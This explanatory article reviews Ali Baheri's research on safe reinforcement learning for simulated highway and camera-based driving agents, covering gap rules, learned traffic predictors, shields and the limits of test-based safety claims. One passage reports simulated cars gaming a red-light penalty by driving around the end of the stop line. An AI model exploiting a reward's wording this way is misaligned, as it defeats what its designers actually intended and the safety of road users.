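# Ali Baheri's research on safe reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles

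## Why is it hard to train a driving agent safely, and what did Baheri start from?

Ali Baheri is an assistant professor of mechanical engineering at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), where he leads the Safe AI Lab. He works on safe reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent that learns by trial and error can avoid dangerous actions. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Ford-Michigan Postdoctoral Fellowship in 2018, a research post at West Virginia University from 2019 to 2022, and the RIT position from 2023. Ford also funded his highway driving research, which he did with engineers from Ford and the University of Michigan. That research started from an existing Ford system, a simulated highway driver that Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) describe in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

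### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) treats driving as a sequence of decisions. At each time step the agent observes a state, which for a car on a highway might be its own speed and lane plus the distances and speeds of its neighbours. It then picks an action, such as braking or changing lane. The simulator returns the next state and a number, the reward, that scores the step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest return, the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted down:

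$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The Ford agent uses 0.9 and makes one decision a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in the current state and chooses well from then on. The best possible Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

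$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and 𝔼 is an average over the possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

In a small puzzle, a computer can keep the Q-values in a table. Highway traffic has far too many states for that, so a neural network called a deep Q-network takes the state as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. During training, the program stores past steps in a memory, draws random samples from it, and moves the network's estimate for each sampled step towards a target, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A second network, the target network, supplies the future values in that target. It is a copy of the main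 network that the program updates only occasionally, which keeps the target from shifting at every step.

The target tends to be too high because all the estimates contain errors and the maximum tends to select an action whose value the network overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) recounts Thrun and Schwartz's 1993 finding that, if the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target can be too high by up to γε(m−1)/(m+1), where m is the number of actions. For twelve actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is about 0.76ε. Van Hasselt and colleagues' remedy, the double deep Q-network (DDQN), uses the main network to select the best next action and the target network to estimate its value, so the same network's errors no longer affect both steps. On Atari video games, the ordinary network's estimates ended well above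 the returns the agent received. DDQN's estimates were much closer, and its scores were higher on several games.

Even with better arithmetic, an agent has to explore to learn what an untried action would do. Under the usual method, ε-greedy, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. (This ε is unrelated to the error bound above.) In Ford's training runs, ε fell from 1 to 0.2 over the first 7,000 episodes and then stayed there. A full episode has 200 decisions, so even late in training the agent made about 40 of them at random.

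This is a bad way to gather information on a highway. Nageshrao and colleagues give the example of a right-hand lane closed off by concrete blocks. An ε-greedy agent in the next lane may have to hit the blocks several times before its Q-value for moving right falls far enough. Four of the Ford agent's twelve actions include a move to the right, so each random choice there has a one-in-three chance of steering it toward the blocks. In a simulator, a crash only forces a restart, though frequent restarts slow learning badly. On a road, it could kill someone, and the agent would need too much practice to learn there anyway. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two city-driving policies in simulation, one on 57 years of driving and the other on 630. Researchers are therefore interested in safe exploration, which means trying new actions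 during training while limiting the dangerous ones.

Even after training, when it has stopped exploring, an agent can still rank a bad action first, because its network was trained on only a sample of traffic situations and has to generalise to the rest. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write that RL agents in general are not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions when they act on their best current knowledge. Small error rates also add up. An agent that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so if one in 100,000 were bad, it would make a bad decision about every 28 hours of driving.

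### Four ways to add safety

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls unsafe behaviour the most important obstacle to using RL in real vehicles. Dimitar Filev and Ilya Kolmanovsky co-wrote both this survey and the highway work with Baheri. Published remedies fall roughly into four kinds, which designers often combine.

The simplest approach is to reduce the agent's reward when it collides or leaves too small a gap. The agent then weighs danger against speed and comfort, and enough of either can outweigh the penalty. It also optimises the penalty exactly as the programmer wrote it. Sisask and colleagues penalised their simulated cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and ran the light without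 a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected by hand.

A constraint on expected cost takes danger out of that trade. Each dangerous event carries a cost, separate from the reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) stays within a limit b:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le b$$

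*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents this as the field's standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. The limit applies to an average, so if a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred complies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that many such methods can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

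A shield checks each action the agent chooses before it reaches the car, and blocks or replaces any that would violate a safety specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a formal specification and an abstract model of the surroundings, which makes a safety proof possible. A hand-written rule can also filter the agent's actions, but it may not come with such a proof.

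Finally, a system can use a model to predict how traffic will move. Li and colleagues describe a lane-change system that turns each action into a planned trajectory, compares it with the predicted trajectories of nearby cars, and replaces high-risk actions with safer ones. Models can also be used for training. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) describes training a policy on futures simulated by a learned model, with predicted rewards and costs. In both uses, the protection depends on the quality of the predictions. Baheri's addition to the Ford agent, a learned predictor whose warnings become penalties, is another example of this approach.

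### The Ford highway agent

In Nageshrao and colleagues' system, the neural network only chooses a manoeuvre, once a second, and conventional feedback controllers turn that choice into steering and throttle. Each manoeuvre combines one of four actions along the road (maintain speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard) with one of three across it (keep lane, move left, move right). The network's input is 27 numbers: the relative distances and velocities of up to six surrounding vehicles, plus the car's own forward speed, lateral position and lateral speed.

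The simulated world is equally simple. A three-lane loop represents an endless straight highway, and each episode starts with between 1 and 30 cars at random positions within 250 m of the agent. The model treats every car as a point mass with a position and a velocity, and leaves out tyres, engines and bodywork. The agent can speed up or slow down by 2 m/s each second, or brake at twice that rate in an emergency, and a lane change takes five seconds. The other drivers have random top speeds and sometimes change lanes at random. Unlike real drivers, they never run into the back of the car ahead in their own lane.

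The reward has three equally weighted driving goals: a desired speed, a desired lane position and a safe distance to the car ahead. Each contributes zero when the agent meets it and falls towards −1 as the agent strays. The speed term, for instance, is

$$r_v = e^{-(v - v_{\text{des}})^2/10} - 1$$

so driving 2 m/s off the desired speed costs 0.33 and driving 5 m/s off costs 0.92. By the corresponding formula for distance, following at 20 m when the safe distance is 40 m costs 0.63. Taken alone, then, these terms can make tailgating cheaper than slowing down. Ford's engineers adjusted the desired speed to the traffic, which eases the conflict, but nothing in the three goals forbids a dangerous gap.

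That task falls to what Nageshrao and colleagues call a short-horizon safety check, which examines each action before the car carries it out. Its central rule is

$$d - T_{\min} \times v > d_{\min}$$

where d is the gap to another vehicle, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, T_min is a minimum time to collision and d_min is a minimum gap. (Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.) Ford set T_min to 3 seconds and d_min to 15 m. If the car ahead is slower and the rule fails, the check overrides the agent's choice of speed. It commands hard braking when the time to collision is 2 seconds or less, ordinary braking when it is above 2 and up to 3 seconds, and constant speed beyond that.

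At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the rule requires a gap of more than 45 m, so all of the following gaps are too short.

| Gap | Gap minus 3 s × 10 m/s | Time to collision | Replacement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 m | 4 s | Maintain |
| 25 m | −5 m | 2.5 s | Brake |
| 15 m | −15 m | 1.5 s | Hard brake |

The first and last rows can be carried forward with the paper's one-second equations of motion, assuming the car ahead holds its speed. From 40 m, the check keeps the speed constant for a second, brakes for two, brakes hard for one and brakes again. The cars end up at equal speeds and 4 m apart, so the agent avoids a crash but finishes well below the 15 m minimum. From 15 m, the agent brakes hard at once and still hits the other car, because it closes 10 m in the first second and 6 m in the next. The coarse time step is part of the reason, since smooth braking at the same rate would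 need only 12.5 m. Even so, a replacement action that the algorithm labels "safe" is a sensible reaction, with no proof that it will prevent a collision.

The check is stricter for lane changes. It rules out any move off the edge of the road and applies the gap rule to the car ahead and to the cars in front and behind in the target lane. It continues throughout the five-second manoeuvre and steers the car back if the rule is broken.

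The agent also learns from the actions the check rejects. The training program keeps two stores of experience, a safe buffer for ordinary steps and a collision buffer for dangerous ones. When the check rejects an action, the program stores the state and the rejected action in the collision buffer with a collision reward, as if the crash had happened, and the car carries out the replacement instead. Training then draws samples from both buffers. The target for a safe-buffer step is the usual DDQN one, reward plus discounted future value, while the target for a collision-buffer step is the collision reward alone, because no future reward follows a crash. The agent can therefore learn that an action is bad without carrying it out. If no crash follows the replacement, the program records it in the safe buffer as the action taken. This avoids a fault that Könighofer and colleagues warn of in careless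 shield designs, where the agent credits the action it chose with the result of a different one.

Without the check, the DDQN agent never learned a usable policy and always ended in a collision. With it, the agent converged in about 2,000 episodes, at most 111 hours of simulated driving, and its average reward per decision reached about −0.025, where the maximum was zero. In light traffic it also drove faster on average than conventional rule-based controllers, but this advantage disappeared as traffic grew heavier and changing lanes stopped helping. The two buffers were only marginally better than prioritised experience replay, an established method of choosing which memories to train on, so most of the improvement came from the check.

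Nageshrao and colleagues then kept the check on after training and counted how often it intervened. With the network frozen, the count settled at a constant level. When they kept retraining the network on each newly rejected action, the count fell steadily over 30,000 episodes but never reached zero. They suggest that the network's approximation errors and the rigid, static safety rules caused the remaining interventions. They report the trained agent's rewards, speeds and interventions, but interventions are not crashes, and they give no collision rate. The result does show that the agent never became safe enough to drive without the check, even by the standard of this simple rule.

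In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) kept the two buffers, the three reward terms and the gap rule, which they renamed the handcrafted safety module. They took up the complaint about rigid rules, arguing that a fixed rule may fail to prevent collisions because surrounding drivers behave in such varied ways, and may also restrict the car's movements more than it should.

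## How do Baheri's driving systems use predictions, and what did the experiments find?

Baheri and colleagues supplemented the gap rule with a dynamically-learned safety module, a neural network that predicts the traffic around the car over the next few steps. If the module predicts that the agent will get too close to another vehicle, the agent receives a penalty immediately, without having to crash first. The team presented the system at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in October 2020. Baheri had already published an extension in July that considers several possible futures. A separate project from the same period used a similar predictor to drive from camera images.

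### The highway algorithm, step by step

The setting is still a simulated three-lane highway with up to six neighbouring cars, but the network now takes 20 inputs instead of 27. Eighteen describe the neighbours, including their relative distances and speeds along the road, and two give the agent's own speed and lateral position. The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and eight outputs, one for each action. Combining four speed choices with three lane choices would give twelve actions, and the paper does not explain which four are left out.

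At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It picks an action by the ε-greedy method.
2. It checks the action against the gap rule. If the action fails, the program stores it in the collision buffer with a large negative reward, −R_handcraft, and substitutes a safer one.
3. It carries out the action and observes the next state and the reward.
4. If the result counts as a collision, it stores the step in the collision buffer with the same penalty. Otherwise the step goes into the safe buffer with its ordinary reward.
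5. It predicts the next k states and applies the gap rule to each of them. If any state fails, it stores the step in the collision buffer with a second penalty, −R_dynamic.
6. It draws a batch of past steps, half from each buffer, and updates the Q-network.

Most of this comes from the Ford agent, and the main addition is step 5. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items. This lets it detect trends, such as a car that has been closing in for several seconds. It takes recent states and actions as input and outputs the predicted states. The paper gives no value for k or for either penalty.

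Ordinary Q-learning can also link an action to a crash several steps later, but slowly. The penalty moves back roughly one step at a time as the program updates the network, and the discount factor of 0.9 shrinks it at each step, so a penalty of −10 is worth about −5.9 five steps earlier. The penalty also moves back only if the agent has no good way out, because each target uses the best action available in the next state. The predictor applies the whole penalty to the earlier action immediately, which is why Baheri and colleagues expect it to speed up learning as well as prevent collisions.

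In the highway system, the prediction comes after the car has carried out the action, so it can only make the agent less likely to choose that action again. Only the handcrafted module can override the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding based Reachable Zonotopes for Autonomous Vehicles* (Raeesi, Khosravi and Sarhadi, 2025) describes a shield that uses prediction more directly. It predicts the state an action leads to and checks whether it is safe.

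Baheri and colleagues use the same gap rule to decide whether a predicted state counts as an accident. With Ford's settings, a predicted gap of 14 m would count as a violation even if both cars were travelling at the same speed. The new module may address their complaint that fixed rules detect some dangers too late, but not their complaint that such rules can restrict the car too much, because it applies the same rule to more states.

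### What the predictor learns from

To train the predictor, the team first trained an agent without the dynamically-learned module, then recorded a long history of its states and actions as it drove in the simulator. The paper's "historical driving data" all comes from these simulated drives.

An already trained agent is an awkward source of data for this purpose. It has learned to avoid most trouble, so its record probably contains few of the tight situations in which predictions matter most. The new agent takes many random actions at first, which will put it in states that the earlier agent seldom visited. Later, as it learns to avoid the penalties, its driving may differ from the record in other ways. These differences matter because neural networks often predict badly on inputs unlike their training data.

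Another problem is that the predictor receives only past states and actions, while the cars' positions five steps ahead depend partly on what the agent does in the meantime. Its predictions therefore assume that the agent will keep acting as the earlier agent did. An exploring agent that behaves differently could receive a penalty for a situation its own actions would not lead to, or avoid a penalty it should have received.

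Baheri and colleagues propose retraining the predictor periodically. The agent would train for, say, 100 episodes, and then the team would test it, collect new data and retrain the predictor, repeating the cycle until the results stabilized. This would bring the predictor's data closer to the situations that the current agent meets. They suggest using incremental learning methods, which add new information to a network without training it again from scratch. They expected retraining to reduce collisions but left it as future work. Neither of the highway papers reports how accurate the predictions were.

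### One update, worked through

In the published listing, the algorithm puts a step in the safe buffer before it consults the predictor. If the predicted outcome is bad, the step also goes into the collision buffer, which leaves the agent with two contradictory records of one action. The example below is a reading of that listing with invented numbers, and the program the team ran may have handled the case differently.

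Suppose the agent moves left and nothing bad happens. The reward is −0.05, and the best Q-value in the next state is −0.5. The target for the safe-buffer copy is

$$-0.05 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$$

The predictor then forecasts that the gap will become too small three steps later, so the program stores a second copy in the collision buffer with a penalty of −10. Targets from that buffer don't include future rewards, so the target for this copy is −10.

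Let the network's current estimate be −0.5, and let each update move it a tenth of the way towards the target. An update on the collision copy takes it to −1.45, and a following update on the safe copy brings it back to about −1.36. If the program draws the two copies equally often, the estimate keeps falling until the two pulls balance. That happens where the average squared error is lowest:

$$L(Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(Q + 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(Q + 10)^2$$

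The slope of this curve is 2Q + 10.5, which is zero at Q = −5.25. This gives the move left a value halfway between those of an ordinary manoeuvre and a certain crash, so the agent will avoid it whenever it has an alternative worth about −0.5. That is reasonable if the forecast was correct, but after a false alarm the agent avoids a harmless move, and nothing in the listing removes the mistaken record.

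The balance also depends on the sizes of the buffers. Each buffer supplies half of every batch, so if the safe buffer holds 100 times as many steps, the program draws any single collision record 100 times as often as its twin in the safe buffer. The estimate then settles near −9.9. Dangerous steps should be rarer once the agent drives reasonably well, so a forecast may easily outweigh what actually happened. A real network won't match this calculation exactly, because similar states share the same weights and affect one another's estimates.

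### The highway experiment

The team trained three policies: a plain DDQN, a DDQN with the handcrafted module, and a DDQN with both modules. Each trained for 3,500 episodes of up to 200 steps. As in Ford's simulations, the number of cars and the behaviour of the other drivers varied at random. The team paused training every 100 episodes to measure the average reward. The policy with both modules had a higher average reward than the one with only the handcrafted module.

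After training, Baheri and colleagues froze the two policies that had safety modules and tested them 3,000 times in traffic of 6 to 24 cars. They report that the policy with both modules had "significantly fewer collisions" and that both policies had more as traffic grew heavier. The direction of the result supports their idea, since the two policies differ only in the predictor.

The size of the improvement is much harder to judge. The paper reports collision counts only as bars in a chart, on a scale from 0 to 30. It is also unclear whether the 3,000 tests were the total or the number at each of the 19 traffic levels. A bar of 30 collisions would mean a crash in 1% of runs if each level had 3,000 tests, but in about 19% if the 3,000 were split evenly among the levels. The paper describes no repeated training runs or statistical tests, though two RL agents trained in the same way can turn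 out differently by chance.

It is also unclear whether the predictor ran during the tests. The team describes evaluating the frozen policies "with and without dynamically-learned safety module", which could mean that the predictor kept running, or only that one of the policies had trained with it. The second reading fits the algorithm better, because the predictor in the listing only creates penalties for the network to learn from, and a frozen network no longer learns. Unless the team gave the predictor an additional role during testing, the improvement must come from what the network learned in training. The handcrafted module, by contrast, can replace actions after training, as it did in the Ford system.

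Baheri and colleagues write that even one collision is unacceptable in an application like autonomous driving, and that they aim to reduce the number further.

### Three possible futures

A single prediction can mislead when traffic might develop in quite different ways. Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to brake, leaving a gap of 10 m, or to keep going, leaving 30 m. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 20 m, which is wrong in both cases. If the minimum gap is 15 m, a safety check that ignores closing speed would accept that prediction, even though braking would leave only 10 m.

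Baheri (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network*, therefore replaced the single prediction with several. A mixture density network outputs a probability distribution made up of several bell curves:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \mu_i(x),\ \sigma_i(x)^2\big)$$

Here x is the input, y is the future quantity to predict, and each bell curve has its own centre μ, spread σ and weight w. The weights add up to 1 and give the probability of each curve. In the example above, the network could centre one curve at 10 m and another at 30 m, each with a weight of 0.5. Baheri used three curves, intending each to represent a different driving behaviour, and combined them with a recurrent network to produce three possible trajectories. The training data again came from a simulated agent that had no learned safety module.

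The program checks every predicted state in all three trajectories and penalises the agent if any of them breaks the gap rule, regardless of how probable that trajectory is. If the three trajectories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a violation in the last brings the same penalty as a violation in the first. Weighting by probability would reduce a penalty of −10 to −0.1 for the 1% trajectory.

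Ignoring the weights is cautious, which is defensible when the rare event is a crash, but it increases false alarms. If each of the three trajectories had an independent 5% chance of showing a violation that would never occur, the agent would receive an undeserved penalty about 14% of the time. The check also ignores the spread of each curve, so a vague prediction counts as much as a precise one.

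The rest of the algorithm is nearly the same, but the listing has no step that replaces an unsafe action, even though the text describes a gap that the system must ensure before it executes an action. The listed algorithm only penalises the agent afterwards, with a single penalty for actual and predicted violations. Going by the listing, the agent in this version trains without an override.

Baheri compared policies with no predictor, the single prediction and the mixture. Each trained for 3,000 episodes, and 3,000 test runs followed with 6 to 24 vehicles. The mixture version earned the highest average reward and had fewer collisions than the earlier systems, though the collision counts, too, appear only in a chart. The higher reward is some evidence that false alarms did not make the agent too cautious, because driving slowly would have lowered its reward. Exaly's *Ali Baheri publications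 by year* (2024) lists a 2022 journal version in *Results in Control and Optimization*.

The experiment does not show why the results improved. Checking three trajectories instead of one gives the agent more penalties, whether or not the three futures are realistic. A single predictor with a larger minimum gap would also have produced more penalties, and comparing it with the mixture would have helped to show whether the improvement came from the extra penalties or from realistic predictions. Baheri also did not test a version that took the probabilities into account.

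### Driving from camera images

Both highway agents receive exact distances and speeds from the simulator, whereas a real car has to extract these from its sensor data. In *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving*, Baheri, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2020) trained an agent whose only input was images from one front-facing camera. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. The agent had to reach a goal before time ran out, and a collision ended the episode.

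The system has three parts, which the team trained one after another. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image from 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three colours) to a code of 128 numbers, from which another network can approximately rebuild the image. The second part, a recurrent network, takes the current code and action and predicts the code of the next image. In learning to do this, it builds an internal summary of how the scene is changing.

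The third part, the controller, turns the current code and that summary into steering, acceleration and braking. It is a single layer of weights, small enough to train with an evolutionary method that needs only the total reward from each attempt. The method repeatedly tests many sets of weights, keeps the best 20% and samples new candidates based on them. The reward increases with progress towards the goal and gains in speed, and decreases when the car strays onto the pavement or into the opposite lane.

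The recurrent network here predicts one step ahead and gives the controller useful information, but unlike the highway system, this one does not check the predictions for danger. It has no gap rule, collision buffer or action override. The reward has no collision term either, so an agent that crashes loses only the reward it would have earned by driving on.

The team collected five hours of human driving in one CARLA town to train the first two parts, then tested the whole system on 50 pairs of start and goal points in a second town. They compared its results with those from an earlier CARLA paper for three other approaches: a modular system with separate perception, planning and control; imitation learning, which copies recorded human driving; and a standard RL agent. The table gives the percentage of straight-driving episodes that each completed.

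| Test conditions | Baheri and colleagues | Imitation learning | Modular system | Standard RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New town | 98 | 97 | 92 | 74 |
| New weather | 100 | 98 | 100 | 86 |
| New town and new weather | 88 | 80 | 50 | 68 |

The system far outperforms standard RL in every row. Its lead over imitation learning in a new town is too small to mean much, since one episode in 50 equals two percentage points. When both the town and the weather are new, the lead is eight points, or four episodes if each again equals two points. The system also handled this combined change better than the modular one did, which suggests that the learned code captured more than the appearance of one town. Still, the team did not rerun the other methods under its own conditions, and straight driving is a narrow test.

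Baheri and colleagues also emphasise that they needed only five hours of driving data, against 14 hours for imitation learning and 12 days for standard RL. This comparison probably understates how much driving their method needed. The five hours went into the encoder and the predictor, but the controller also had to try out many sets of weights, and the paper does not count those trials. They presumably took place in CARLA itself, because the predictor outputs image codes, not the distances, speeds and lane positions that make up the reward.

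The team says that performance depends heavily on the quality of the learned model, which is hard to get right in complex surroundings, and that a compressed image may not hold enough information for difficult driving. They planned to combine the compressed image with physically meaningful measurements such as distances, the kind of input the highway agents already had. In the hardest condition, 12% of episodes failed, but the paper does not separate crashes from timeouts, so the safety record is unclear.

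## Do these driving systems guarantee safety, and how do they compare with other methods?

A safety guarantee is a proof that a condition, such as "the car never causes a collision", holds under stated assumptions, either always or with a given probability. Baheri's highway papers contain experiments but no such proof, and the two safety modules lack a guarantee for different reasons.

### Overriding an action and penalising it

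The handcrafted module's override works however badly the network is trained, so a safety proof could cover only the module's gap rule. But that rule considers only the current gap and closing speed, which is too little to prove safety.

Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 20 m apart. The closing speed is zero and the gap exceeds the 15 m minimum, so the situation satisfies the rule. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s², while the agent can manage only 4 m/s², the hardest braking in Ford's simulator. Even if the agent reacts at once, the gap shrinks by 2t² metres in t seconds, and the cars collide after about 3.2 seconds.

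The dynamically-learned module discourages dangerous actions but does not block them, so the agent can still take one while exploring, or later if its estimated Q-values are wrong. If the predictor misses a danger, it triggers no penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that punishing an agent for unsafe choices does not guarantee that its final policy will avoid them, so their shield has to stay on after training. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues make the same point in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* about agents that learn to cross intersections by being punished for collisions.

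### What 3,000 test runs can show

No number of test runs can show that a system meets the standard that Baheri and colleagues set themselves: "even a single collision is not acceptable". Tests can only put an upper limit on the collision rate. If every run independently has the same probability p of a collision, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

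Even 3,000 runs without a collision would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one collision per 1,000 runs. A run lasts up to 200 steps. If each step is one second, as in Ford's system, 1,000 full-length runs amount to about 56 hours of driving, or 6,000 km at 30 m/s. Showing that the rate is below one collision per million kilometres would take about 500,000 collision-free runs.

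The reported tests included collisions, so they cannot support even the one-in-1,000 limit. If 1% of runs had a collision, that would mean one about every 5.6 hours. Any such figure applies only to traffic like the simulator's.

Baheri has also studied ways to search for failures in simulation instead of waiting for random tests to produce them. Such a search can prove a system unsafe by finding a crash, but it may miss crashes, so finding none doesn't guarantee safety.

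### Do three predicted futures measure uncertainty?

The mixture version of the predictor outputs three trajectories with probabilities. These probabilities capture uncertainty about what traffic may do next, but not uncertainty from gaps in the network's training data. If the simulated drives Baheri used for training never included, say, a lorry stopped across two lanes, the network has no basis for a forecast. It will still output three trajectories with probabilities that add up to 1, and all three may be wrong, with no warning that the situation is unfamiliar.

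Baheri's highway systems do not use a common method of detecting unfamiliar situations, which is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on others.

Kamran and colleagues keep learned uncertainty estimates out of the safety check. The check assumes that measured distances and speeds may be off by three standard deviations, that an unseen car may be approaching at top speed from just out of view, and that the car ahead may brake to a stop. It permits an action only if the autonomous car could still stop before the crossing point or clear it in time. Within those limits, the agent learns the full distribution of returns for each action, not just the average, and can drive more cautiously when outcomes vary widely. In simulation, it needed 83% fewer safety interventions than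 a rule-based policy but took slightly longer to cross. If the learned distribution is wrong, the ride may be slower or rougher, but the safety check still applies.

### Intrinsic fear

Baheri and colleagues name intrinsic fear as the closest earlier work. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) observed that deep Q-networks forget. Once an agent has learned to avoid crashes, uneventful steps replace the old crashes in its memory, and it can start crashing again. The Ford system's collision buffer addresses the same problem by including dangerous examples in every batch.

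Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the fear model F, to estimate the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program labels the states just before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model learns from equal shares of both, and its output lowers the target for the Q-network:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

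Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and this version has no discount factor. The penalty is proportional to the estimated danger, whereas Baheri's predictor triggers the full penalty or none. The fear model also keeps learning as the agent does, while Baheri's predictor stays fixed. But the fear model needs real catastrophes to learn from, which Baheri's predictor doesn't because the gap rule defines which predicted states count as dangerous.

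Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the fear penalty can sacrifice, but not on the number of catastrophes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most q, then the best policy under a fear penalty of weight λ earns an average reward at most λq below the optimum. With λ = 2 and q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. In their experiments, fearful agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely in two simple environments. In the Atari game Asteroids, they earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than ordinary agents.

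### Proofs and their assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does have a safety proof. They treat safety as a game in which the environment can make any move its model allows, and the agent responds. An algorithm computes in advance all the states from which the agent can avoid danger forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states.

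The shielding example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before the agent can close it, if nothing flows out. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 the tank could reach its limit. Ford's gap rule has no equivalent calculation, so it can command hard braking when a collision is already unavoidable.

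The proof holds only if the model covers everything the environment can do. On a highway, the model would have to assume limits on how hard other cars brake and how suddenly they change lanes. A real driver may exceed these limits if they are tight, but loose limits may leave the agent with almost no permitted actions.

Some newer shields allow a small, stated risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit, both during and after training. The agent divides its risk allowance among possible next states. For example, an agent with a 1% allowance could take an action that leads with equal probability to a state with a 0.5% allowance or one with a 1.5% allowance. The method requires knowing the probabilities of all transitions that matter for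 safety, and nobody knows these for highway traffic.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that the safety guarantee weakens when less is known about the probabilities involved. When the probabilities are known, the method is safe from the start of training. When it estimates them from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. When it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the only guarantee is that the estimates will eventually converge. The main proofs cover problems small enough to store in a table.

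### Predicting everything that traffic could do

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff apply this kind of reasoning to highway driving. They compute the whole area that each nearby car could reach, given physical limits and traffic rules such as a ban on driving backwards, whereas Baheri's networks predict one or three likely futures.

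For each manoeuvre, a planner generates possible paths and adds full braking to the end of each. A manoeuvre counts as safe if one of its paths stays clear of all those areas and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe. The agent may choose only safe manoeuvres. If there are none, a cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over. The Ford system has no verified fallback.

The team trained and tested agents on recorded traffic from German highways. It removed one car from each recording and asked the agent to reach that car's final position. The table combines results for two network designs, with and without this safety layer.

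| Training | Testing | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Without layer | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| With layer | With layer | 0% | 75–88% |
| Without layer | With layer | 0% | 87% |
| With layer | Without layer | 23–27% | Far less often |

The agents in the last row trained behind the layer, so they never experienced danger or learned to avoid it. They relied on the layer for safety and drove badly once it was gone. Baheri's agent may cope better without its override, because it receives a penalty for every action the gap rule rejects, but his team did not report that test.

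The zero-collision results leave out collisions that the agent did not cause, such as another car running into it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues excluded these because recorded cars cannot react to the agent. The proof also depends on correct physical limits. If a real car can brake harder than the model assumes, the predicted area is too small and the agent may accept an unsafe manoeuvre. Training with the layer also took 16 times as long, even though it needed only a third as many steps.

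### Are fixed rules too rigid?

Baheri and colleagues also apply their criticism of fixed rules to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal requirements for self-driving cars that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. They add that such rules do not generalise to unknown situations.

Rules like these come with explicit conditions. RSS sets safe distances using assumed limits on reaction time and braking, and its guarantee applies while those assumptions hold. An unexpected manoeuvre breaks the guarantee only if it exceeds those limits. Baheri's criticism is fair in that case, but a learned predictor can fail too, and nobody has stated the conditions under which it is reliable.

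The complaint fits Ford's gap rule better. Krasowski and colleagues use this formula for the distance a following car needs:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a_{\max}} + v_f\,t_{\text{react}}$$

The speeds of the following and leading cars are v_f and v_l, a_max is the maximum braking of both, and t_react is the reaction time. With braking of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs a gap of 92.5 m, while a car at 15 m/s behind one at 5 m/s needs 40 m. The closing speed is 10 m/s in both cases, so Ford's rule requires 45 m each time, which is far too short in fast traffic and slightly longer than necessary in slow traffic.

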